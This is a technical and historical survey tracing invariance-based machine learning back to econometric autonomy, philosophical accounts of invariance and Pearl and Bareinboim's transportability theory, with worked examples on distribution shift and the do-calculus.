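# From causal transportability to invariance-based learning in machine learning, 2012–2020

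## Distribution shift and causal models

Invariance-based machine learning methods train a predictor on data from several settings and try to keep only the relations between input and output that hold in all of them. Their developers took the idea from the study of cause and effect, where economists had argued since the 1940s that a causal relation should still hold when the conditions around it change. Transportability theory, a related field that Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim began in 2011, concerns when a result from one population can be applied to another. Invariance-based learning took shape between 2012 and 2020 because models that predict well on the data their makers collected often predict badly elsewhere.

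A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. An environment, or domain, is a setting in which data are collected, such as a hospital, a country or an experimental condition. Each environment has its own probability distribution. The environments that supply the training data are the sources, and the one in which the model has to work is the target.

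### Learning from a single distribution

In supervised prediction a learner receives examples, each consisting of an input x and a label y, and has to find a rule f that predicts the label of new inputs. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gave the problem its standard form. Inputs arrive independently from a distribution P(x), a "supervisor" attaches a label to each according to a conditional distribution P(y|x), and both distributions are fixed but unknown. A loss function L(y, f(x)) measures how far a prediction lies from the true label. The quantity to minimize is the risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution:

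R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))]

We can't compute the expected loss because we don't know the distribution. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) instead picks the rule with the smallest average loss on the training examples. Least-squares regression is ERM with squared error as the loss, and neural networks are ordinarily trained by ERM too. In an example from Vapnik, a network trained by ERM on 9,709 digits from a US Postal database misread 5.1% of 2,007 other digits, while human readers misread about 2.5%.

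ERM is justified because, for a class of rules of limited flexibility, the training error converges to the risk as the sample grows, uniformly over the class. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) stress that this result depends heavily on the assumption that all examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the target environment has a different distribution, the guarantee does not apply there, and a larger sample only improves the estimate of the training distribution.

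*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard example of cows and camels. If most cows in a collection of photographs stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert, a network can reach a low error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The link between pasture and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it predicts the label in training but is not expected to hold elsewhere. Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because pasture predicts cows there too. The paper adds that the common practice of shuffling data makes such problems harder to find. For example, the handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled them so that the training and test sets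 had similar mixes of writers. This discarded the record of what had varied from writer to writer.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution of input and label:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The choice between the two factorizations of the joint distribution is a matter of convenience as long as the distribution stays the same. It becomes important when the distribution changes, because a change to only one factor in one factorization will generally alter both factors in the other.

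Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting a person's risk of lung cancer in five years' time from recent smoking habits. If we ignore confounding factors, as Storkey does, a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the risk associated with a given habit, so the best prediction for each x stays the same.

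Covariate shift can still harm predictions when the model is too simple to represent the true relation. If the true relation is a curve and the model is a straight line, the best line depends on where the inputs lie, so a line that fits the training region may fit the target region badly. In 2000, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced a method that gives more weight to training points from regions that are common in the target. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) makes the related point that a learner with a small sample may pick a simple function that fits well only where the training inputs were dense.

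Label shift, also known as target shift or prior probability shift, occurs when P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. The usual example is medical diagnosis, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also uses. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. The best prediction then changes. Suppose that 90% of people with flu cough and 10% of people without flu cough. If one person in ten has flu, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. In an epidemic in which half the population has flu, the probability is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. An estimate of P(flu|cough) made before the epidemic is therefore wrong during it, even though the rates of coughing with and without flu have not changed. The prediction can be corrected by applying Bayes' rule with the old P(X|Y) and the new P(Y). If the new P(Y) is unknown, it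 has to be estimated from unlabeled target data, and *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows how to do this with any existing classifier, even an inaccurate one.

Unlabeled inputs cannot show which of the two assumptions is right, because P(X) changes in the flu epidemic as well as after a smoking ban. Researchers usually choose between them by causal direction. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) pairs the split P(X)P(Y|X) with problems in which the input causes the label, and P(Y)P(X|Y) with those in which the label causes the input. Both assumptions can hold at once, for instance when the input determines the label with certainty. More often, neither holds. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) reports that covariate shift and label shift remain the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but that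 critics have found each insufficient on its own for common adaptation tasks. Describing the remaining cases requires a more detailed account of what can change, which causal models provide.

### Structural causal models, interventions and environments

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents, or direct causes. A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable:

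X_i := f_i(parents of X_i, U_i)

The noise variable U_i stands for everything the model leaves out. The sign ":=" marks an assignment, in which the right side produces the left, so solving the equation for a parent does not give a causal relationship. Most work assumes that the arrows form no cycles and that the noise variables are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes. The joint distribution is then the product of the factors P(X_i | parents of X_i), one for each variable. Each factor, or the equation behind it, is called a mechanism.

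An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. The simplest kind, written do(x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Other interventions may only alter the variance of a noise term. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues use the correlation between storks and human births to show how observing a variable differs from intervening on it. The number of storks in a region may help to predict its birth rate, but bringing in more storks will not raise that rate. Observational training data are enough to make the prediction but not to determine the effect of the intervention.

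A change of environment can be understood in the same way, as an intervention by nature, history or an experimenter. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a geographical example. Altitude affects temperature, so the causal factorization of weather-station data is P(altitude)P(temperature|altitude). Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but air cools with height in both, so P(temperature|altitude) should be much the same in the two countries. P(altitude|temperature) should differ because it also depends on the distribution of altitude. They hypothesize more generally that small changes of distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. This is a conjecture about the world that does not follow from the definition of a causal model.

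Storkey had explained how this affects prediction. While nothing changes, a model with its causal arrows reversed can predict as well as the true one, because both can describe the same joint distribution. After an intervention in the system, a conditional distribution that runs against the causal direction will generally no longer be accurate, however well it predicted before.

### An example with three variables

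A small model makes these points exact. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

X1 := N_1
Y := X1 + N_Y
X2 := Y + N_2

The three noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. X1 could be a patient's exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of a lung disease, and X2 the reading of a device that measures severity with some error, all on scales centred on zero. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2. The variance of N_Y is 1 in every environment. The variances of X1 and N_2 are both 1 in environment A and both 4 in environment B, so hospital B has patients with more varied exposure and a less precise device.

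Take any linear rule aX1 + bX2. Substituting the equations gives its error as

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)X1 + (1 − b)N_Y − bN_2

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. With v for the variance of X1 and s for that of N_2, the mean squared error is

(1 − a − b)²v + (1 − b)² + b²s

The first term is zero when a = 1 − b. The remaining error is smallest at b = 1/(1 + s), where it equals s/(1 + s). In A, the best rule therefore puts weight 1/2 on each input and has error 0.5. In B, it puts 4/5 on X1 and 1/5 on X2 and has error 0.8. The best rule gives X2 less weight when the device is less accurate.

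Regression on X1 alone has slope 1 and error 1 in both A and B, because Y is X1 plus independent noise. Regression on X2 alone has slope (v + 1)/(v + 1 + s), which is 2/3 in A and 5/9 in B.

Suppose a third environment, C, has a device so poor that N_2 has variance 100. The table gives the mean squared error of four rules. The variance of X1 in C does not affect these errors, because each rule's weights add up to 1. One of the rules comes from ERM on equal amounts of data from A and B, where the average variance of N_2 is 2.5, so the best weight on X2 is 1/3.5, or 2/7.

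| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (X1 + X2)/2, best in A | 0.5 | 1.25 | 25.25 |
| (4X1 + X2)/5, best in B | 0.68 | 0.8 | 4.64 |
| (5X1 + 2X2)/7, ERM on A and B | 0.59 | 0.84 | 8.67 |

The rule X1 does not do badly in any environment here, but its error in A is twice what it needs to be. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how far the device can deteriorate. The ERM rule has a lower error than X1 as long as the variance of N_2 is below 6, and the rule (4X1 + X2)/5 does as long as it is below 9. Someone who knew that no hospital had a device worse than B's would do better to give X2 a small weight than to drop it. If the variance has no known limit, every rule that gives X2 any weight has an unlimited worst-case risk. Arjovsky and colleagues aim to minimize this worst case, the largest risk over all environments that might occur. Their environments include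 one that sets X2 to a million, in which (X1 + X2)/2 would predict a severity of about half a million.

In this example, the kind of shift also depends on which inputs the model uses. For a model that uses X1 alone, the move from A to B is a covariate shift. For a model that uses both inputs, it is neither covariate shift nor label shift, since P(Y|X1, X2), P(Y) and P(X1, X2|Y) all change. Suppose instead that only the variance of X1 changed, from 1 to 4, and the device stayed as good as in A. For a model with both inputs, this would be a covariate shift, and the model could keep its weights of 1/2. For a model with X2 alone, it would be a label shift, and the best slope would move from 2/3 to 5/6.

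Published versions of the example vary different quantities. Arjovsky and colleagues fix the variance of X2's noise at 1, while X1 and the noise of Y share a variance of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best weight on X2 is then 10/11 and 20/21, so ERM relies almost entirely on the effect, X2, and neglects the cause, X1. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) fixes the variance of Y's noise at 1 and varies that of X2's noise, as here. The choice matters for tests of invariance because some require a rule's errors to have the same distribution in every environment.

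X1 predicts well because of a general result that is useful to somebody who knows the causal graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that, in linear structural models, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variables other than Y. The result does not cover interventions on Y itself. If a new treatment halved the effect of exposure, so that Y := X1/2 + N_Y, the rule X1 would have error 1.25 in a population like A's and 2 in one like B's.

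Most people who train models do not know the causal graph, but they can compare regressions fitted to data from A and B. The slope on X1 alone is the same in both environments, while the weights that involve X2 differ, which points to the right rule. However, if both hospitals had used a device with noise variance 1, the weights on X1 and X2 would have been 1/2 in each, and the data would not have shown that hospital C would be different. A rule can also be the same in every environment without being useful. Always predicting zero is one such rule, and its error is 2 in A and 5 in B. The questions are therefore when a relation can be expected to hold in a new environment, and whether data can show which relations will.

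## Invariance under intervention as a test of causation, 1938–2003

Economists encountered statistical relations that fit the data well and then failed long before machine learning researchers did, and Arjovsky and colleagues cite their work as a source of the idea of invariance. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum on the statistical model of business cycles that Jan Tinbergen had built for the League of Nations. Hendry and Morgan (1995) published the memorandum as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch praised the model as perhaps the most important advance in its field for years, but he denied that it tested any theory of the business cycle. Tinbergen had more or less taken for granted that the curves he fitted to data were the relations that economic theory describes.

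Frisch had a geometric reason for his doubt. If three variables obey two linear equations, each equation confines the observations to a plane, so they must lie on the line where the two planes cross. Frisch concluded that any attempt to recover the two planes from such data is futile, as Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer (2011) report in *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach*. Infinitely many planes pass through the line and fit the data equally well.

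### Autonomy

Trygve Haavelmo, Frisch's student and assistant, took over the term "autonomy" and developed it in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). His example is a car put through speed tests on a flat, dry road. The tests could establish a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's maximum speed, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed. But the driver would learn nothing from it about how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The relation has little autonomy because it depends on many other relations holding at the same time. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are much more autonomous, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

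To define the degree of autonomy, Haavelmo considers the class of all structures that might describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation. A relation is more autonomous the larger the share of those structures in which it holds. He calls a relation formed by combining several others "confluent". It holds only when all of them do, so it can never be more autonomous than any of them. Solving a system of equations produces confluent relations. The solved equations describe the data as well as the original ones, but if one original equation changes, the other original equations still hold, while the solved ones will in general all change.

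Haavelmo's interest-rate example shows how badly a confluent relation can mislead. It simplifies a theory by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Let I be investment, S saving, P the price level, r the banks' interest rate, and r* the rate at which investment would equal saving. With m and k positive, the theory is

I − S = −m(r − r*)
dP/dt = k(I − S)

so a rate above r* makes prices fall. Suppose that for some years the banks protect their liquidity by raising the rate whenever investment exceeds saving and lowering it in the opposite case, so that dr/dt = c(I − S). Substitution then gives

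dP/dt = (k/c) dr/dt

Prices and the interest rate now rise and fall exactly together, but only while the banks keep to their habit. Anyone who used this relation to choose a new interest policy would expect a higher rate to raise prices, although the theory predicts that a rate held above r* lowers them.

Haavelmo thought that no formal method could show which relations are autonomous. Autonomy depends on whether a relation would hold under hypothetical changes, but data show only how long it has persisted under the changes that happened to occur. He considered finding autonomous relations a matter of "intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art."

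John Aldrich's *Autonomy* (1989) traces the concept of autonomy from Frisch through Haavelmo into classical econometrics. Two later economists made the concept more precise. In 1953 Herbert Simon defined a causal order among variables by the order in which a system of equations determines them. Because rewriting the equations algebraically can change this order, he tied it to interventions that alter particular equations and leave the rest unchanged. Leonid Hurwicz argued in 1962 that a system is "structural" only relative to a specified class of modifications. According to Leamer (1985), the members of the Cowles Commission, the research group that published Simon's paper, concluded that causal inference requires a model and prior notions about causal direction.

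### The Lucas critique and super exogeneity

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that fitted relations are likely to break when policy changes, because people and firms act on their expectations, which depend on policy. The coefficients of an equation that describes their behaviour therefore depend on the policy in force when the data were collected.

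One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, suppliers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. They produce more when they think their own price has risen relative to others, and they mistake part of any general price rise for such a change. In the simplest case, total output follows

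output = normal output + a(inflation − expected inflation)

If inflation has averaged 2% for years, people expect 2%, and the data follow a stable relation in which each extra point of inflation raises output by *a*. A government that tries to exploit this relation by raising average inflation to 6% will get no extra output once people expect 6%. The coefficient *a* also shrinks as the general price level becomes more volatile, because suppliers then attribute more of any price change to general inflation.

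Lucas also estimated how large such errors can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had calculated the effect of a tax credit on investment as though firms expected every credit to be permanent. Firms that expect a credit to lapse have a reason to invest while it lasts. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, Lucas found that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect implied by Hall and Jorgenson's assumption. He expected a better treatment of delays to reduce the figure somewhat.

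He did not deny that the large economic models of the time made good short-term forecasts, but he argued that this success is no evidence that a model can predict the results of a new policy. He proposed treating a policy as a rule and estimating how people's behaviour varies with the rule, which means looking for a relation with more autonomy.

Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard turned this concern into a testable condition in *Exogeneity* (1983). They split the joint distribution of an outcome y and an explanatory variable z into two factors, each with its own parameters:

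P(y, z) = P(y|z; λ1) P(z; λ2)

The variable z is weakly exogenous if the quantities of interest depend on λ1 alone and no restriction links λ1 to λ2. It is super exogenous if, in addition, λ1 stays the same under a given class of interventions that change λ2. Super exogeneity thus requires that every intervention in the class produce only a covariate shift. Where it holds, the Lucas critique does not apply to those interventions. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998) explain this connection in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* and illustrate it with a small model of UK money demand.

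Testing super exogeneity requires a period in which the distribution of z changed, for instance because a central bank adopted a new policy. In the procedure that Engle and Hendry described in 1993, an investigator models z by itself, finds the dates when its behaviour shifted, and adds indicators for those dates to the regression of y on z. If z is super exogenous, the indicators should have no effect, because the shifts reach y only through z. Passing the test is evidence of invariance only to the kinds of shift that occurred, which Haavelmo called persistence. Autonomy must still be assumed.

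### Invariance in the philosophy of explanation

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defined causal relations by their invariance under intervention. On his account, a generalization that relates X to Y is causal, and can explain Y, if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on X. An intervention takes control of X away from its usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is independent of Y's other causes. Hooke's law, which makes the extension of a spring proportional to the force on it, fails when the spring is overstretched, but it still describes a causal relation because it holds for a range of forces. Some causal relations are therefore more invariant than others, but a relation that fails under every intervention on X is not causal. For example, barometer readings predict storms but don't cause them, since moving the needle by hand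 has no effect on the weather.

Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of biology, also arranges generalizations on a scale, but she ranks them by the stability of the conditions they depend on. Interventions play no special part in her account. The link between barometer readings and storms can be stable in her sense, because the atmosphere and the instruments keep working as they do, but it is not invariant in Woodward's sense. Someone who only wants to forecast storms can rely on it as long as nobody tampers with the barometers.

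In 1999, Woodward and Daniel Hausman had added a requirement called modularity for whole systems of equations. If each equation represents a distinct causal mechanism, it should be possible to intervene on one variable, overriding the equation that determines it, without disturbing the other equations. The do(x) operation in structural causal models relies on the same assumption, since it replaces a single equation.

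The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright objected both to modularity and to the loose way others had linked invariance with causation. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (2003), she complains that others use "intervention", "invariance" and "causal claim" in several senses as if the differences did not matter, although the thesis linking invariance to causation is false for some combinations of those senses. She also treats the claim that causal relations are invariant and the claim that invariant relations are causal as separate, each needing its own proof.

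### Are causal relations invariant?

Cartwright restricts her theorems to deterministic systems with linear causal laws. In her first theorem, an intervention on a variable q creates a new system in which q has a fixed value. The new system lacks the laws that determined q and any laws that depended on them by substitution, but keeps all the others. She proves that a true equation states a causal law exactly when it stays true under every such intervention on its right-hand variables, singly or in combination.

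Cartwright notes that the proof that causal laws are invariant is trivial. An intervention on a cause removes the laws that determine the cause but leaves in place the law by which the cause acts on its effect. This follows from the definition of an intervention, which assumes that one law can change while the others stay the same. In *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention*, Kawalec (2013) argues that this half of the theorem fails for a class of cases once interventions are limited to those an investigator's procedures would license.

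Cartwright objects to modularity because the causal connections in real systems often cannot be changed separately. Her best-known example is a carburettor, in which the shape of a single chamber fixes the strength of several causal connections at once. Reshaping the chamber to alter one connection also alters others, yet all of them are causal. Hausman and Woodward answer that connections which cannot, even in principle, change separately do not belong to distinct mechanisms, and that a correct set of equations would not represent them as if they did. This reply defends modularity partly by definition. It does not guarantee that the variables in a particular data set correspond to mechanisms that change one at a time, which a learning method would need.

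In *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, Cartwright argues that causation has no single characteristic feature and that no one method can detect it in every system. On this view, invariance would be a good test of causation in some systems and a poor one in others.

A causal relation can also remain constant while the statistical relation between the same variables changes. Suppose that a hidden variable U affects both X and Y:

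X := U + N_X
Y := X + U

The causal effect of X on Y is 1 in every environment. If the hidden common cause U and the noise N_X in X both have variance 1, the regression of Y on X has slope 1.5. If an intervention raises the variance of N_X to 3, the slope falls to 1.25. Economists knew of this problem. In the proceedings of *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a speaker remarks that the link between an old and a new economic regime may be the value of a parameter rather than the expected value of y for given x. The theorem of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen avoids the problem by assuming no hidden common causes. Without that assumption, a method that looks for a constant regression can reject a true cause.

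### Are invariant relations causal?

The converse fails in a simple example. Let D be a drop in atmospheric pressure, B the resulting fall of a barometer, and S the strength of the storm that follows:

D := U_D
B := D + U_B
S := D + U_S

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives S = B − U_B + U_S. This equation holds for all values of the three noise terms, however the weather or the instrument varies. But it is not a causal law, since the barometer does not produce the storm. Cartwright uses systems of this form to show that any true equation is "invariant" if an intervention means only a change in the values that enter a fixed set of laws. The derived equation fails if someone sets the barometer by hand, because B then no longer equals D + U_B. Her first theorem relies on this stronger kind of intervention.

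An investigator who sees only B and S has a harder task. The regression of S on B has slope var(U_D)/(var(U_D) + var(U_B)). If the barometer has some error, the slope differs between a region with calm weather and one with variable weather, and the investigator can conclude that the relation is not a causal law. If the barometer is perfect, U_B is always zero, so the slope is 1 and the whole distribution of S given B is the same in every region, however much the weather differs. Statisticians later based invariance tests on this kind of comparison, but here the relation would appear invariant no matter how many regions were compared. The investigator could discover that it is not causal only by interfering with the barometer itself.

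Cartwright's second group of theorems gives a condition under which variation inside an unchanged system is enough to test whether an equation is causally correct. Every variable on the equation's right-hand side must have a cause of its own that can vary while all the other independent causes in the system stay fixed. The equation is then causally correct if it predicts the resulting change in the outcome. Varying U_B by one unit changes the barometer by one unit but leaves the storm unchanged, so the equation S = B fails. She considers the condition hard to apply because the causes that must stay fixed include ones the investigator has never thought of. Arbitrary manipulation is not a complete safeguard either, because a manipulation can coincide by chance with a change in some other cause.

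## Transportability theory, 2011–2016

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Elias Bareinboim, then his doctoral student, assumed that an investigator can already say where two populations may differ, and worked out what the investigator can then conclude. They largely set aside the question Haavelmo and Cartwright had asked, which was how anyone could know which relations will still hold after a change.

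In a transportability problem, researchers know from an experiment how a treatment X affects an outcome Y in a source population. They want to know the effect in a target population, where they can observe people but not experiment on them. The source might be a trial in Los Angeles and the target New York, or the two might be the same town at different times. Epidemiologists often reserve "generalizability" for a related problem, in which the study's participants come from the target population. *Transporting* illustrates the difference with a trial of aspirin among US physicians (preliminary results published in 1988). Extending its result to all eligible physicians is generalization, while extending it to men who are not physicians is transport.

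Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that the existing literature mostly listed "threats", meaning things that can go wrong when a result from one setting is applied to another. They wrote that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Pearl and Bareinboim wanted to state the assumptions under which applying the result to the new setting is valid.

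### Selection diagrams

The theory starts from a causal graph that the source and target populations share. A selection diagram adds square nodes labelled S to this graph. An arrow runs from an S-node to a variable whenever that variable's equation, or the distribution of its noise, might differ between the two populations. The S-node stands for all the unlisted factors behind the difference. A variable with no S-node is assumed to have the same mechanism in both populations, and these assumptions make transport possible. An investigator who knows nothing about how the populations compare must draw an S-node at every variable, which makes the source experiment useless for the target.

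Write P for probabilities in the source and P* for those in the target. Moving from one population to the other amounts to conditioning on S, so with S = 1 for the target,

P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x), S=1)

A causal effect is transportable if, in every model that fits the diagram, it can be uniquely computed from the observational and experimental distributions of the source and the observational distribution of the target. To show that an effect is not transportable, one has to find two models that fit the diagram and have the same distributions but different effects in the target.

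### The do-calculus

The do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995, consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule has a condition on paths in the graph, and a path may follow arrows in either direction. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a node that at least one of the path's arrows leaves. A path is also blocked if two of its arrows meet head to head at a node, called a collider, and the set contains neither the collider nor anything it affects. Colliders are different because learning about a common effect can make its causes dependent. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if we learn that at least one came up tails, then heads on one coin implies tails on the other. A set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, and the variables are then independent given the set.

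Rule 1 adds or removes an observation:

P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.

Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z.

Rule 3 adds or removes an action:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w)

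if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into any Z-node that is not an ancestor of a W-node.

To transport an effect, the investigator applies the rules of do-calculus until no term contains both a do-operator and S. The investigator then estimates the terms with a do-operator from the source experiment and the terms with S from observations of the target.

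### Three transport formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim's standard example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to use in New York, where people are older on average. Age, Z, affects both who takes the treatment and how they fare. A hidden factor may also affect both X and Y, so observing New Yorkers is not enough. The only S-node points to age. Averaging over age groups gives

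P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z, S=1) P(z|do(x), S=1)

Rule 1 removes S from the age-specific effect P(y|do(x), z, S=1). Without the arrows into X, the only path from S to Y is S → Z → Y, and conditioning on age blocks it. Rule 3 removes do(x) from P(z|do(x), S=1), since the treatment doesn't change anyone's age. (Without the arrows into X, every path between X and Z runs through the collider Y.) The result is the transport formula

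P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

Suppose that under treatment the outcome occurs with probability 0.2 in the young and 0.6 in the old. If half the people in the source population are young, the probability in the trial is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. If one fifth of the people in the target population are young, the probability there is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52.

Demographers have reweighted results this way for a century and call it standardization. The diagram adds a criterion for choosing the variables to reweight by. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if, together with X, it d-separates S from Y after the arrows into X are removed. Any S-admissible set of variables measured before treatment can replace age in the formula. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) described selection diagrams as the only published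 formal framework its authors knew of for choosing these variables.

The criterion matters when the measured variable is only a proxy. Suppose that neither study recorded age, and Z is now a score for language skill. Age affects the score, the choice of treatment and the outcome, but the score itself affects neither treatment nor outcome. The two cities have the same age distribution and differ only in how skill depends on age, so S points to Z. The path from S to Y is now S → Z ← age → Y. Z is a collider on it, and the path stays blocked as long as we do not condition on Z. Rule 1 therefore removes S at once:

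P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x))

Reweighting by skill would introduce an error here. Suppose the outcome probabilities are the same as before, half of each city is young, and 20% of the young and 80% of the old in Los Angeles score high. Four fifths of high scorers there are then old, so the outcome probability in the trial is 0.52 among high scorers and 0.28 among low scorers. If 60% of the young and 80% of the old in New York score high, 70% of the whole city does, and reweighting gives 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.448 instead of the correct 0.40. The error arises because high scorers in New York are younger than those in Los Angeles, and the response depends on age.

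Suppose instead that skill depends on age in the same way in both cities, but only one fifth of New Yorkers are young. The right answer is again 0.52, but reweighting by skill gives about 0.44 and using the trial's figure unchanged gives 0.40. Neither study recorded age, so the measured data are not enough to tell which situation holds. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude from examples like this that transportability is a causal notion and cannot be determined from statistics alone.

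Their third case concerns a variable that the treatment changes. Let X be a drug, Z a biomarker such as cholesterol, and Y heart disease. The drug acts on the disease both through cholesterol and in other ways, and a hidden factor affects both X and Y. The populations differ in how cholesterol responds to the drug, so S points to Z. Averaging over Z gives the same starting expression as before, with cholesterol in place of age. Rule 1 again removes S from P(y|do(x), z, S=1), because X and Z together block every path from S to Y. The distribution P(z|do(x), S=1) still depends on x, so Rule 3 no longer applies to it. But nothing hidden affects both the drug-taking and the cholesterol, and Rule 2 therefore turns do(x) into an observation of x:

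P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|x)

The weights are the shares of drug users in the target population at each cholesterol level. Suppose that among treated people the risk of heart disease is 0.1 at low cholesterol and 0.5 at high cholesterol. If 80% of treated people in the trial had low cholesterol, their overall risk was 0.18. If only 50% of drug users in the target have low cholesterol, their overall risk is 0.30. The age formula would instead weight by cholesterol in the whole target population, which gives 0.42 if few people there take the drug and 20% have low cholesterol. If a hidden factor might affect both drug use and cholesterol, researchers could run a second trial in the target that measures only cholesterol, which is quicker than waiting for heart disease.

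An S-node that points only to X can be ignored, because it represents a difference in how readily people in the two places take the treatment, and randomization in the source removes that difference.

### When transport is impossible

The smallest diagram in which a causal effect cannot be transported has two measured variables, X and Y. X affects Y, a hidden variable U affects both, and an S-node points to Y. The source experiment does not identify the effect in the target, because Y responds differently there. Observational data from the target do not identify it either, because U confounds X and Y.

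Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove the point with two models. All variables are 0 or 1, U is a fair coin, and X := U in both models. The expression A ⊕ B equals 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. In model 1, Y := X ⊕ U ⊕ S. In model 2, Y := 1 if S = 1 or X ⊕ U = 1, and 0 otherwise.

In the source, S is 0 and both equations reduce to X ⊕ U, so the models agree on every observation and every experiment. In the target, S is 1. People who choose their own X there always have X = U, and Y is 1 in both models. But if an intervention in the target sets X to 1, Y equals U in model 1, so it is 1 half the time, while in model 2 it is always 1. No amount of the permitted data can show whether the probability that Y is 1 under this intervention is 0.5 or 1.

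Transport can fail even when the S-node does not point to Y. If Z in the age example is income instead, and unmeasured childhood health affects both income and the outcome, then the path S → income → Y is open unless we condition on income. Conditioning on income blocks that path but opens S → income ← childhood health → Y, where income is a collider, because people with equal incomes in the two cities will tend to differ in childhood health. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, give a hidden common cause of Z and Y as their example of when transport fails whatever the sample size.

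### Completeness

In 2012 Bareinboim and Pearl proved that an effect P*(y|do(x)) is transportable exactly when the rules of do-calculus can separate the do-operators from the selection variables S. Their 2013 algorithm, sID, finds the required sequence of rules, when one exists, for any selection diagram. These completeness results exclude the possibility that an effect seems impossible to transport only because the investigator missed a sequence.

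The sID algorithm splits the effect into factors, one for each group of variables linked by hidden common causes. It takes a factor from the source experiment if the factor is the same in both populations, or from observations of the target if they determine it. If neither holds, sID stops and returns a pattern in the graph called an s-hedge. Roughly, an s-hedge is a group of variables linked by hidden common causes that includes the treatment and leads to the outcome, with an S-node pointing to a member other than the treatment. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that an effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it.

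A successful run also shows what researchers need to measure. Suppose that X affects W, W affects Z, Z affects Y, and the populations differ in how Z depends on W. For one such diagram Pearl and Bareinboim derive

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) Σ_w P(w|do(x)) P*(z|w)

so the trial does not have to estimate the joint effect of X on W, Z and Y.

The guarantee assumes that the diagram is right and that the distributions are known exactly, as if samples were unlimited. It also covers only conclusions that hold whatever form the equations take. An investigator who assumes that the equations are linear, or that the treatment works equally well at every age, can sometimes transport an effect that sID rejects.

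### Several sources and data fusion

Pearl and Bareinboim soon extended the theory to more than one source. In medicine and the social sciences, researchers usually combine studies by meta-analysis, commonly by taking a weighted average of their estimates. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, objected that this means "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas." He proposed drawing a selection diagram for each study relative to the target and using only the parts of each study shared with the target. For instance, a study of a population with a different age distribution from the target's cannot give the overall effect in the target, but it can still improve the estimate of how the outcome depends on treatment at each age.

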